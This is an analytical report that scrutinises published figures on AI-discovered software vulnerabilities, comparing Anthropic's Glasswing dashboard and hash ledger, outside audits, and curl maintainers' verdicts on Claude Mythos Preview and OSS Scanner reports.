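| Unit | Announced total | Who decided what counted |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 from Anthropic's open-source search | The AI system |
| Rated high or critical by the AI system | 6,202 from the same search; 11,353 from OpenAI's Codex Security in 30 days | The AI system |
| Validated by people working for or with the developer | Over 500 from Opus 4.6, as told to Axios; 1,094 rated high or critical from Anthropic's open-source search | Anthropic staff, outside researchers or hired firms |
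| Reported by partners | Over 10,000 rated high or critical, from about 50 Glasswing partners | Probably the partners |
| Given CVE identifiers | 10 from Aardvark, 14 from Codex Security | Organisations that issue CVE identifiers |
| Patched | 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22; 1,072 in two Chrome versions, as SecurityWeek reported | Maintainers |
| Marked as fixed | Over 70,000 by people and over 500,000 by software, for Codex Security | Human reviewers or software |

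The figures from Anthropic's open-source search can be compared with one another because they describe successive steps of one search, but any comparison needs to allow for reviewers having reached only part of it. Codex Security's 11,353 and the Glasswing partners' ten thousand are similar in size but measure different things. The first comes from the tool's own ratings of its customers' code, and the second from what about 50 organisations told Anthropic about flaws in their own code.

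Before-and-after comparisons are more reliable when the same organisation judged the findings both times. Mozilla credited Opus 4.6 with 22 Firefox vulnerabilities and Mythos Preview with 271, which is good evidence of improvement even though the two searches may have differed in effort. The Chrome comparison has the same advantage, but it reflects everything Google did to find bugs, including how many people and computers it assigned to the search.

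The companies' totals cannot be added together because they may include some of the same flaws. Google and Microsoft are Glasswing partners, so a flaw that either found with Mythos Preview could appear in both its own total and Anthropic's. Models from different companies may also have found the same flaw independently.

### What the developers concluded

Anthropic concluded that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that checking and fixing flaws had replaced finding them as the hard part of securing software. In *Introducing CodeMender*, which presented Google DeepMind's automatic repair agent, Popa and Flynn (2025) had already predicted that people alone would find it increasingly difficult to keep up with the vulnerabilities that AI discovers.

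A backlog of reports is a real problem for maintainers but only weak evidence that a model is an expert, because bad reports can overwhelm maintainers as easily as good ones can. OpenAI acknowledged in its Patch the Planet announcement that even the best models produce many false positives.

Anthropic reported in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document describing its tests of the model, that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help. It said that it had restricted the release "based on these findings", because attackers could use the same abilities. Anthropic added in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The thresholds that the card assesses under that policy concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems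 and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic therefore never had to specify how many flaws would justify holding a model back, how severe they must be, or who would judge them.

The number of flaws was probably not the deciding reason for restricting the release of Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 to the public, with new controls against misuse, on the day it announced 500 of them. The larger change in April was in the ability to write exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that this ability was one of Anthropic's primary motives for the restricted release.

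Other published thresholds do cover hacking and determine which safeguards a model needs before release. Lbath and colleagues note that developers assess these thresholds mostly through their own evaluations. Such an evaluation can still lead to a real discovery. While testing the safety of GPT-5.5, OpenAI staff used it to find a Firefox flaw, which Mozilla patched two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. According to OpenAI, the patch prompted five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw. If so, the teams were probably relying on the same flaw, which would be unusually good outside evidence that it mattered but would also mean that human experts had found it too.

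Anthropic later relaxed its restriction on who could use the models. In its May report, it said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing models like Mythos Preview, but that it hoped to release such models generally once it had them. In June it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. In October it announced that Glasswing members would move into a programme with three tiers of access, to which security professionals can apply. All three tiers include the newer Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the automatic filters that block risky requests. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified defenders, but it supported that launch with benchmark scores as well as discoveries. On CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, the model scored 85.6%, against 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

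### The argument that proof arrives late

Developers have a good reason to publish totals without describing the flaws, since coordinated disclosure requires them to keep the details private for a time. In early 2026, Anthropic kept a flaw's details private for the usual 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch. For findings it had published only as hashes, it promised to release the files behind them within 135 days of reporting the flaws. It called disclosed vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" of what models can do.

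A short public record in the first few months is very weak evidence against a large claim. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after it released Opus 4.6, which is less than one disclosure period. Anyone who waited for the public record on Opus 4.6 to fill up would have been assessing a model that Anthropic had already surpassed. The low number of patches by May 22 was also to be expected, because most deadlines had not passed and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic probably missed some patches too, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

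However, the 90 days begin when a maintainer receives the report, and by May 22 Anthropic had reported only about 530 serious flaws, so the period had not begun for most of the 6,202 candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. As long as such a backlog remains, a developer can attribute any shortage of confirmed flaws to delay. A fairer test would count how many of the flaws reported by a particular date turned out to be real once their deadlines had passed.

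### The critics' first reply

Critics objected as soon as the first large total appeared. When Bruce Schneier covered the Opus 4.6 claim on his security blog in *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026), a reader complained that Anthropic had given details of only three of the hundreds of flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck recalled in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the small amount of evidence about Mythos Preview had made him wonder whether Glasswing was mostly marketing. By November he had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic. He still considered AI effective at finding vulnerabilities, but did not think this depended on any single company's model.

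In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. He also wrote that Mythos Preview was no better than other models at finding flaws. One reader pointed out that he couldn't know that either without the missing data. Another found the timing suspicious because it was so close to Anthropic's stock market listing.

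Anthropic and OpenAI gain from large totals because they sell the models that find the flaws and the tools that help fix them. Lbath and colleagues point out that many reports of AI capability come from the organisations that build the systems and are rarely comparable. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that anyone did, and some of the claims were awkward for the companies making them. Anthropic reported its own low number of patches, and Google has little reason to invent a thousand security bugs in its own browser, Chrome.

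In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher, answered the charge of advertising. He argued that vulnerability research suits language models because it involves familiar patterns and quick feedback, and that AI companies are rich enough to buy real results and don't need to fake them. The companies' wealth is a good reason to believe that the 500 flaws exist, but it makes the total less informative about the model's skill, because a company that spends enough can get a large total from an inefficient system.

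Disclosure rules still allow a developer to publish what it spent, how many runs failed and who rated the flaws. It can also publish a hash of every report it counts, so that outsiders can check later that the reports existed when it announced its total.

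## Anthropic's public ledger and the audits of it

On May 22, 2026, the day it reported on Project Glasswing, Anthropic opened a public dashboard for its own search of open-source software. The dashboard gives a total for each stage from candidate to patch and includes a ledger with one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Outsiders can compare the entries with the totals, as Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck did in June, September and November. *Glasswing* (2026), an article on the German AI news site KIberblick, points out that neither the totals nor the ledger includes flaws that Glasswing partners find in their own software. Outsiders therefore can't check the partners' ten thousand flaws this way.

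### How the ledger works

Each entry contains a hash, as Anthropic's April disclosures had for a handful of flaws. To produce it, Anthropic writes up the finding in a file with a fixed layout. The file lists the project, the version of the code, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings given by Claude and by the outside firm, and a separate hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic runs this file through SHA-3-512, a standard hash function. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

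Before telling the maintainer, Anthropic publishes only the hash and a date. Once it has sent the report, it adds the entry's status, the discovery date and the severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, it reveals the project and the type of bug, and links to a page from which anyone can download the original file. Checking the file takes one line of Python:

```python
hashlib.sha3_512(open("finding.json", "rb").read()).hexdigest()
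```

If the file's hash matches the one in the ledger, Anthropic has not altered the file since it published the hash. For example, it can't have raised the severity rating or copied the details from a flaw that somebody else has announced since.

The match doesn't establish when Anthropic found the flaw. In May, Anthropic wrote that the ledger would make it possible to prove a finding's commitment date. In the November version, Anthropic makes a weaker claim. It takes the "Date committed" from its own records, and the date can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. The gap could be long because Anthropic updates the ledger infrequently, in batches. To know when a hash first appeared, an outsider needs a dated copy of the ledger from that time.

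As with the April hashes, a match doesn't show that the flaw is real, new or important. To find out, somebody has to follow the steps in the file or ask the maintainer. Most candidates also never enter the ledger. On November 2 it had 7,349 entries, while Anthropic counted 37,966 candidates, so Anthropic had made no public commitment about the other 30,617.

Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger. When it withdraws a finding, it marks the entry as withdrawn, so it can't drop the finding unnoticed. But if it does this before revealing the finding, outsiders see only the hash and the date, so they can't tell whether the finding was wrong.

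### The figures for November 2, 2026

The November 2 update appears to be the latest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still quoted its figures on November 30. The table shows the November 2 figures beside those from May 22.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 | November conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
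| Judged valid by the firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |
| Public identifiers | 88 | 733 | Not a count of findings |

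Anthropic's 5,087 reports come from two separate streams, and most of them did not go through the outside firms. Dividing them by the 6,009 valid findings gives 85%, but that is not the share of valid findings that Anthropic reported.

In the first stream, firms reviewed the findings and judged 6,009 valid, of which Anthropic reported 1,862. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report everything its reviewers have confirmed, but it also gives priority to high- and critical-severity flaws and counts duplicates as valid. Some of the remaining 4,147 may therefore be minor or redundant and may never be reported to maintainers, but the published totals don't show how many.

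The second stream is the 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers. The dashboard warns that these may include false positives, but the text above the figures describes all 5,087 as vulnerabilities. In May, Anthropic said it sent unreviewed findings when maintainers asked for them. By November, it described such requests as only one of the circumstances in which it did so.

Lbath and colleagues found that 464 of 1,871 firm-reviewed reports (25%) had led to patches, compared with 165 of 3,216 direct reports (5%). Their count for each group differs by nine from the dashboard's, although the totals agree. The gap in patch rates isn't due to the firms' review alone, because the direct reports were probably less urgent. In May, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had rated only 175 of the 1,129 direct reports high or critical.

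An acknowledgement means only that a maintainer responded, even if only to say that the report is wrong. The share of reports acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November, which may mean that maintainers were falling behind or that many reports were new.

The 733 identifiers consist of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub Security Advisories. They can't be converted into a number of flaws, because identifiers and findings don't match one to one. A finding may have both a CVE record and an advisory. On the November list, one FreeBSD finding has two CVE records, and one GitHub advisory covers three findings in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program. The May figure of 88 isn't strictly comparable with the November total, which includes identifiers for unpatched flaws, because the May figure covered only patched ones.

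The backlog of unreviewed candidates stayed close to 21,000 between May and late August, because the firms reviewed about as many findings as Claude produced. By November 2, it had grown to 31,590, as the candidate total rose by almost 12,000 and the firms reviewed fewer than 1,400 more findings. Most of the added candidates were therefore unreviewed, which matters to anyone using the total as a measure of ability.

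### What the 90.6% and 94.2% rates measure

Anthropic's May report gave a true positive rate of 90.6% for the 1,752 findings that people had reviewed, and the November dashboard gives 94.2% for 6,376 reviewed findings. Neither rate covers all the candidates, which numbered 23,019 in May and 37,966 in November. The security blog flyingpenguin raised this objection to the May rate, and KIberblick raised it to the November rate.

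The objection is stronger than it looks, because reviewers had seen hardly any of the candidates that the model rated medium or low. The 90.6% comes from 1,752 findings, all of which Mythos Preview rated high or critical. The dashboard published that day listed 1,900 reviewed findings of every severity, so reviewers had seen only about 148 of the nearly 17,000 candidates with lower ratings. They confirmed most of those 148, but the sample is tiny, and nobody has said how it was chosen.

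The word "valid" is also broad. It covers bugs that somebody had already reported and "won't fix" findings, which according to Anthropic include bugs in code that attackers can't normally reach and bugs outside the project's threat model. A true positive is therefore a bug that a firm hired by Anthropic considers real, even if the maintainer doesn't consider it a new vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, rejected 19 of the first 34 reports he assessed or published from a recent Anthropic batch, but the 94.2% doesn't include that batch because it came from a scanner that skips human review.

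Anthropic says it relies on the firms because it learns a maintainer's opinion only after sending a report. That is a fair reason to publish the firms' rate first, but maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports by November, so Anthropic could also publish a rate based on their verdicts. Anthropic warns that the firms can make mistakes and that the number of true positives is only one proxy for impact.

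The definition affects how others rate the model. Lbath and colleagues rate Mythos Preview "expert in audited code", their highest category for correctness, partly because of the 90.6% figure. When no human rate is available, they treat about nine correct results in ten as expert performance. The model is barely above that threshold, and a count that excluded known bugs and those outside a project's threat model could put it below.

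The increase to 94.2% also does not necessarily mean that Claude became more accurate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the dashboard of August 26 showed 5,008 reviewed findings, of which 4,576 were valid and the firms had rejected the other 432. The same subtraction for November 2 gives 367 rejections. The number of rejections should not fall as firms review more findings, so at least 65 earlier rejections must have been changed to acceptances or removed from the count.

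If all 1,368 findings added since August had been valid and nothing else had changed, the rate would have reached only 93.2%. Firms may have had good reasons to reverse some verdicts, such as getting a proof of concept to work. Anthropic may also have removed withdrawn findings from the reviewed total, which would raise the rate without any improvement in the model. Its correction notes explain changes to other totals but not to this one.

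### How 1,094 confirmed flaws became nearly 3,900

Anthropic's May projection applied the results of the reviewed findings to all those that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical:

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) = 6,202 × 62.4% ≈ 3,870

The calculation uses the share of findings that reviewers confirmed as high or critical, not the 90.6% they judged real at any severity. It assumes reviewers would confirm the same share of the 4,450 unreviewed findings as of the 1,752 reviewed ones.

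Anthropic did not say how it chose the 1,752. If it chose them at random, the assumption is safe, and sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 3,750 to 4,000. But for its smaller April sample, it sent reviewers the findings that looked most severe. If it did the same here, the rest would probably be confirmed at a lower rate. At half the rate, the total would be about 2,500, of which only the 1,094 needs no projection.

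The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out every candidate that Mythos Preview rated medium or low, and reviewers sometimes raise those ratings. In a comparison Anthropic published with the November figures, firms had raised 38 of 438 such findings to high or critical.

That comparison is a poor test of the projection itself. The firms agreed that 1,373 (96%) of the 1,430 findings Claude had rated high or critical deserved one of those ratings. In May the equivalent figure, leaving out invalid findings, was 69%. Claude may have become better at rating severity, but the comparison covers only findings in the ledger. Because Anthropic reports the most serious flaws first, many findings that the firms downgraded probably never entered it.

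The estimate of 3,900 depends as much on who rates the findings as on the sample. It is an estimate of how many findings Anthropic and its six outside firms would call serious, and maintainers often give lower ratings. Some of the findings may also be duplicates or flaws that others had already reported, so 3,900 is not an estimate of new vulnerabilities.

### VulnCheck's three audits

Garrity's audits compare the ledger with the dashboard above it. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells data on vulnerabilities and on attackers' use of them, and it ends its posts with an advertisement for its products. According to KIberblick, this interest explains the sharp tone of the latest audit but doesn't make the figures wrong. KIberblick's publisher also runs a small AI bug-finding service, which it compares favourably with Anthropic's.

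| Date of audit | Marked "fixed" in the ledger | "Patched" on the dashboard | Withdrawn | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | 27 | 97 | Not given | Not given |
| September 8 | 202 | 421 | 245 | 2 |
| November 9 | 217 | 629 | 419 | 1,654 or 1,670 |

Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, the first audit, found mostly omissions. The ledger lacked CVE-2026-4747, a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured when it launched Glasswing. It gave CVE identifiers for only 14 of its vulnerabilities, although Garrity found that they all had one. Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline, and 168 more would reach it within a month. Some gaps have since closed. The November list includes the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost whose missing identifier Garrity had used as an example.

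*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic's own lists disagreed. The main ledger had 82 CVE records, but the separate list of them had 70. For GitHub advisories, the counts were 77 and 49. Anthropic says it withholds some identifiers until they are public, but this can't explain the differences, because Garrity compared public lists. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, presumably because someone else had found them first or the maintainers had removed them by accident.

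VulnCheck's November audit drew the harshest conclusion, calling the overall result a "staggering failure". It reported that Anthropic had added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes since the September audit. It gave the number of duplicates as 1,654 in the text and 1,670 in a table. The smaller figure is probably right. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) divides the ledger into 4,866 reported entries, 217 fixed, 193 not yet reported, 419 withdrawn and 1,654 duplicates. These add up to exactly 7,349, and 1,670 duplicates would exceed that total by 16.

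Garrity also suspected that a bug inflated the number of entries marked "disclosed". According to EconoTimes, the ledger's filter shows 5,087, which is 221 more than in Poireault's breakdown. The filter most likely includes the 217 fixed entries, since Anthropic had reported those too. That would leave a negligible discrepancy of four.

### Where the audits overreach

The dashboard lists 629 patches out of 5,087 reports, or 12%. This is a better measure of repair so far than the 0.6% found by dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 candidates, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. But the 12% includes recent reports, which maintainers have had less time to address. Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports by May 22, and their 90-day deadlines had all passed by late August. If all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers would have patched 39% of them by November. The true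 share is lower if any of the patches were for later reports, though Anthropic has since struck out some reports as duplicates.

The audit also misleadingly describes all 7,349 entries as "made public", though most of them still show no details. The day after Anthropic opened the dashboard, Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, had warned on a security mailing list that "disclosed" on the dashboard meant reported to maintainers. Most of the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals are direct reports that no outside firm had checked, although Poireault wrote that the 5,276 were validated as real and unique.

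Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. This contradicts Garrity's interpretation of the sudden rise in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. If a finding matches an issue that was already known, Anthropic marks it as withdrawn. Anthropic also has to withdraw an entry when it edits the finding's details, because the edit produces a new hash, so a withdrawal doesn't always mean that the finding was an error.

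The duplicates reflect poorly on Anthropic. Anthropic says in its notes that the total number of reports fell between October and November because many findings it had reported were repeats. The number of direct reports also fell. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports, and removing about 1,650 repeats would leave a number close to November's 3,225. If most of the repeats were among these direct reports, roughly a third of what these maintainers received described a bug that Anthropic had already sent them or was sending at the same time.

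Garrity argued that so many duplicates and withdrawals cast doubt on the 94.2%. Duplicates can't lower the rate, because Anthropic counts them as true positives by definition, and many of them had probably never gone to a firm. But he was right that the rate doesn't show how maintainers later responded to the reports. If the firms also reviewed some repeats, the 6,009 valid findings represent fewer than 6,009 different bugs.

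### The missing 412 patches

The largest discrepancy is between the 629 patches on the dashboard and the 217 fixed entries in the ledger. KIberblick treats the 217 as a subset of the 629, which is plausible. Anthropic defines "patched upstream" as a patch that landed after it sent the report, but its glossary doesn't define "fixed". Some of the 217 may fall outside the 629, since a flaw that a maintainer patched before the report arrived could be "fixed" without counting as "patched upstream".

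A delay is the simplest explanation, but it doesn't seem to account for the whole gap between the dashboard and the ledger. Anthropic may mark an entry as fixed only when it reveals the details, which under its current policy it generally does 45 days after a patch. Garrity's September audit supports this, because he could count the projects behind all 202 fixed entries, and Anthropic hides the project until it reveals a finding. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches when he did the audit. The 45 days had passed for all of them before November 2, so the ledger should have had around 421 fixed entries by then, not 217.

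Anthropic may simply be late. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 16, 2026), it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, but did not say how many. Or some of the 629 may be less certain than the rest. Anthropic said in May that it uses Claude to look for patches that maintainers release without an advisory, and it may wait for a person to confirm the match before marking an entry as fixed.

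Outsiders cannot yet verify about 412 patches, nearly two-thirds of the measure Anthropic considers most reliable. Some of the evidence should appear soon. Anthropic has given the maintainers of the overdue flaws another 30 days and then plans to publish the reports under the policy that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

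## What maintainers conclude when they check the reports

The 94.2% rate on Anthropic's dashboard is based on the verdicts of firms that Anthropic pays, not maintainers. The data-transfer tool curl has one of the most detailed public records of maintainers' verdicts. Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that its code library has thirty billion installations.

### The maintainer as judge

Maintainers know what their software is supposed to guarantee, so they may judge the same code differently from other reviewers. For example, a library's manual may say that the calling program must check a function's input. A reviewer who reads only the function sees a missing check, but the maintainer knows that the caller is responsible for it. Maintainers also have to deal with the consequences of a mistake, which are an unnecessary fix and public warning if they accept a false report, or users left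 exposed if they reject a true one.

Outsiders can inspect many of curl's verdicts. Since October 26, 2026, the project has asked people to use its public issue tracker to report flaws of low or medium severity. A maintainer labels each report as awaiting assessment, and the team then assigns it a severity or marks it as not a vulnerability. Anyone can join the discussion, and the team will reconsider a verdict if someone argues convincingly against it.

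However, maintainers have little time. The talk slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) estimate that each report takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg wrote that they felt relief within days. AI-written reports are often hundreds of lines long, which adds to the risk that an overworked team will dismiss a real flaw.

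Maintainers also have reasons to lean towards calling a flaw an ordinary bug. A confirmed vulnerability makes more work for everyone because it needs an identifier, an advisory and action from users. Stenberg has said that he intends to turn down more reports of flaws that don't hurt any users or existing applications. However, the CVE Program's appeals process discourages refusals. Stenberg expects that if curl refuses an identifier for a real vulnerability, somebody else will issue one, so the team decided against dismissing every low-severity report.

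### Invented reports and the end of curl's bounty

In April 2019 curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a platform that manages such payments. By 2025, language models had made it easy to write a professional-looking report without having found anything. Stenberg's slides describe one such report. The supposedly faulty function did not exist, the debugger session and memory values were made up, and the crash did not happen. Somebody on the team still had to check all this before rejecting the report.

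Curl's maintainers confirmed about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. The project ended its bug bounty on January 31, 2026, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) described the decision as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

The 5% is a poor measure of what AI systems could do at the time. It covers everyone who sent curl a report, including people who hoped for a payment and lost nothing by sending a made-up report. People who used AI more carefully were finding real flaws in the same code. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, argues that mass use of AI lowered the quality of the typical report while raising that of the best ones. AISLE has an interest in saying so, but curl's record supports the claim. By October 2026, Stenberg had credited the company's engineers and their tools with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year,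 more than any other group or person had found in curl.

Invented vulnerabilities had almost disappeared by the spring of 2026, although reports were arriving faster than ever. The confirmed share rose to 15 or 16%, slightly above its level in 2024. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the general improvement in reports to better models, and cites the rise in scores on the CyberGym benchmark from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Better models probably explain much of the improvement, since developers of other projects noticed the same change. But curl had also stopped paying for reports, which removed one reason to send worthless ones, so better models can't explain the whole increase.

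### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in May

As part of Project Glasswing, the Linux Foundation offered Stenberg access to Claude Mythos Preview, but he never received it. Someone who had access scanned curl for him instead and sent him the results on May 6, 2026. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code, and the results listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that he found the word "confirmed" a little amusing, because only the AI had confirmed them.

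curl's security team spent several hours on the five and kept one, at low severity. One of the others was an ordinary bug. The remaining three described shortcomings that curl's own documentation already explains to programmers who use the library. According to the scan's notes on method, the system had checked every candidate against the source code a second time. Such a check can't catch this kind of error, because the code really does behave as the report describes. The mistake lay in assuming that curl promises something else.

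The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. He praised the explanations and called AI tools in general significantly better than any traditional code analyser. But he called the hype about Mythos Preview "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. Those earlier tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

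That comparison favours the earlier tools, as Stenberg acknowledged, because they had already removed the easier bugs. A fair comparison would run all the tools on the same version of the code, with similar effort for each. But Stenberg was judging the results of one scan that he could not adjust or repeat.

### The 45 reports of November

In October 2026 Anthropic launched a free scanning service for open-source projects that sign up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that participants receive the models' reports without human review, and that the service suits projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. curl joined at the end of the month. On November 5 its maintainers received an automated email with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". The scanner had rated one medium severity and 44 low. It also reported 23 ordinary bugs, which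 the maintainers set aside for later.

Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the team's initial verdicts on November 18:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report had the problem backwards. Following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability that it warned about.

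Nine days earlier, VulnCheck counted 19 rejections, six confirmed vulnerabilities and nine undecided reports among the first 34. The confirmed vulnerabilities made up 24% of the reports decided by then, more than twice the later share. Their number then fell from six to five, so the team seems to have changed its mind about at least one.

Stenberg compared the batch with other reports that curl had received in 2026. About 43% of those described an ordinary bug, compared with 80% of the scanner's. The scanner's confirmed share of 11% was below the year's average, but with so few reports this could be chance. Five confirmed reports out of 45 is compatible with an underlying rate between about 5% and 23%, which includes the 15 or 16% confirmed in the spring. The difference in ordinary bugs is too large to explain by chance. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too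 eager to call them vulnerabilities".

He also pointed out that over the year the curl team had become more willing to classify far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, even if it would once have called them low-severity vulnerabilities. Nobody has judged the batch by the old standard, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it could be large. If nine of the 36 ordinary bugs would have counted as vulnerabilities under that standard, the confirmed share would have been 31%.

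The team had a good reason to raise the threshold. AI systems try strange sequences of function calls and combinations of options that hardly any real program would use. Some of these fail every time, so a programmer who used them would notice at once. An attacker usually can't make someone else's program use such a combination, and when they can't, the flaw is real but harmless. With a higher threshold, however, a team may dismiss a flaw as far-fetched when an attacker could create the conditions that trigger it.

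curl's most serious flaw of the year needed elaborate conditions too. A malicious server had to pause an upload, send part of a response and then cancel the transfer, after which it might be able to run its own code on the user's machine. Here the attacker controls much of the sequence. Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw with OSS Scanner and reported it on September 15. The team confirmed it within hours, rated it high, which it had done for only two other flaws since 2021, and moved the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg called the report and its working demonstration "awesome".

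Tong reported this flaw separately, so it is not among the 45. Including it would raise the confirmed share only from 11% to 13%, although it mattered far more to users than the other five confirmed flaws combined. The confirmed share measures how many of the reports a project can trust, but it barely reflects the value of the best one.

Stenberg's other comments on the November batch were mixed. The reports came with files that reproduced the problems, and many included a proposed patch. Some patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Most of the problems were theoretical ones that no user had run into. He was glad to have the bugs, but wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

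### Two false positive rates for the same reports

The 45 reports were right 11% of the time as reports of vulnerabilities and 91% of the time as reports of some real problem. The corresponding false positive rates, for both of Anthropic's scans, are:

| What counts as a false positive | May, 5 reports | November, 45 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that is not a vulnerability | 4 (80%) | 40 (89%) |
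| Anything that is not a real bug | 3 (60%) | 4 (9%) |

By the first definition, the scans did about equally badly. By the second, the November scan looks much better, but mostly because the May scan listed about twenty bugs under a separate heading. Nearly all of those bugs were real. If they are included, roughly 22 of the May scan's 25 findings were real problems, or 88%, close to November's 91%.

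The scans differed much more in the share of findings they labeled vulnerabilities. In May the system applied that label to five of about 25 findings, and in November to 45 of 68. The number of labeled vulnerabilities therefore rose ninefold, while the number the maintainers accepted rose from one to five. Anthropic may have set the later system to report anything that might matter, which would make sense for a service that projects choose to join.

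The definition used can also change how a system ranks. Lbath and colleagues usually rate a system as expert if about nine in ten of its results are correct, and "below the bar" if most of them fail. They accept only real vulnerabilities, so on this batch alone OSS Scanner would be below the bar, but it would be roughly expert if ordinary bugs counted. Some of the published rates they rely on do count ordinary bugs. They treat RepoAudit, an academic code-auditing agent, as expert because maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs it reported. The companies that received reports from XBOW, a commercial agent, judged 72% of 886 closed reports to be genuine.

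The 91% is also more comparable than the 11% to the outside firms' 94.2%, since Anthropic counts "won't fix" findings as true positives. The two rates may therefore describe much the same ability, noticing that code does something wrong. The 11% is the relevant figure for a claim about vulnerabilities, with allowance for curl's raised threshold. The 91% is relevant to a claim about finding mistakes in mature code, and is impressive for reports that no human had checked.

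### wolfSSL, the Linux kernel and GNOME

wolfSSL, the company where Stenberg works on curl full time, reached a very different verdict on Mythos Preview. It makes a library that encrypts internet connections, and it was already testing the code with fuzzers, static analysers, its own AI tools and thousands of dollars' worth of Claude Opus and other models each month. Anthropic's researchers then ran Mythos Preview on the library, and their findings led to eight CVE records and a new release. wolfSSL wrote that none of the other models had found these flaws and that Mythos Preview was as good as the hype on its own code.

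wolfSSL did not say how many findings it had rejected, so this account gives no confirmed share. Lbath and colleagues do give one, of 97%, based on a post that the company published in October. It is the highest share in their comparison, which has curl's 5% at the other end. But the comparison doesn't define "confirmed" or give the number of reports. If wolfSSL counted ordinary bugs, its 97% belongs beside curl's 91%, and the contrast nearly disappears. If it counted only vulnerabilities, it belongs beside the 11%.

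The evidence from the Linux kernel is less precise. Anthropic links to a message on a kernel mailing list to support its claim that maintainers now receive high-quality reports. Tarreau remarked that most of the bugs reported through the kernel's security team are regular bugs. Both can be true, since a good report can describe an ordinary bug, as at curl. Tarreau gave no percentage, but "most" implies that fewer than half of all the reports, including those made without AI, described vulnerabilities.

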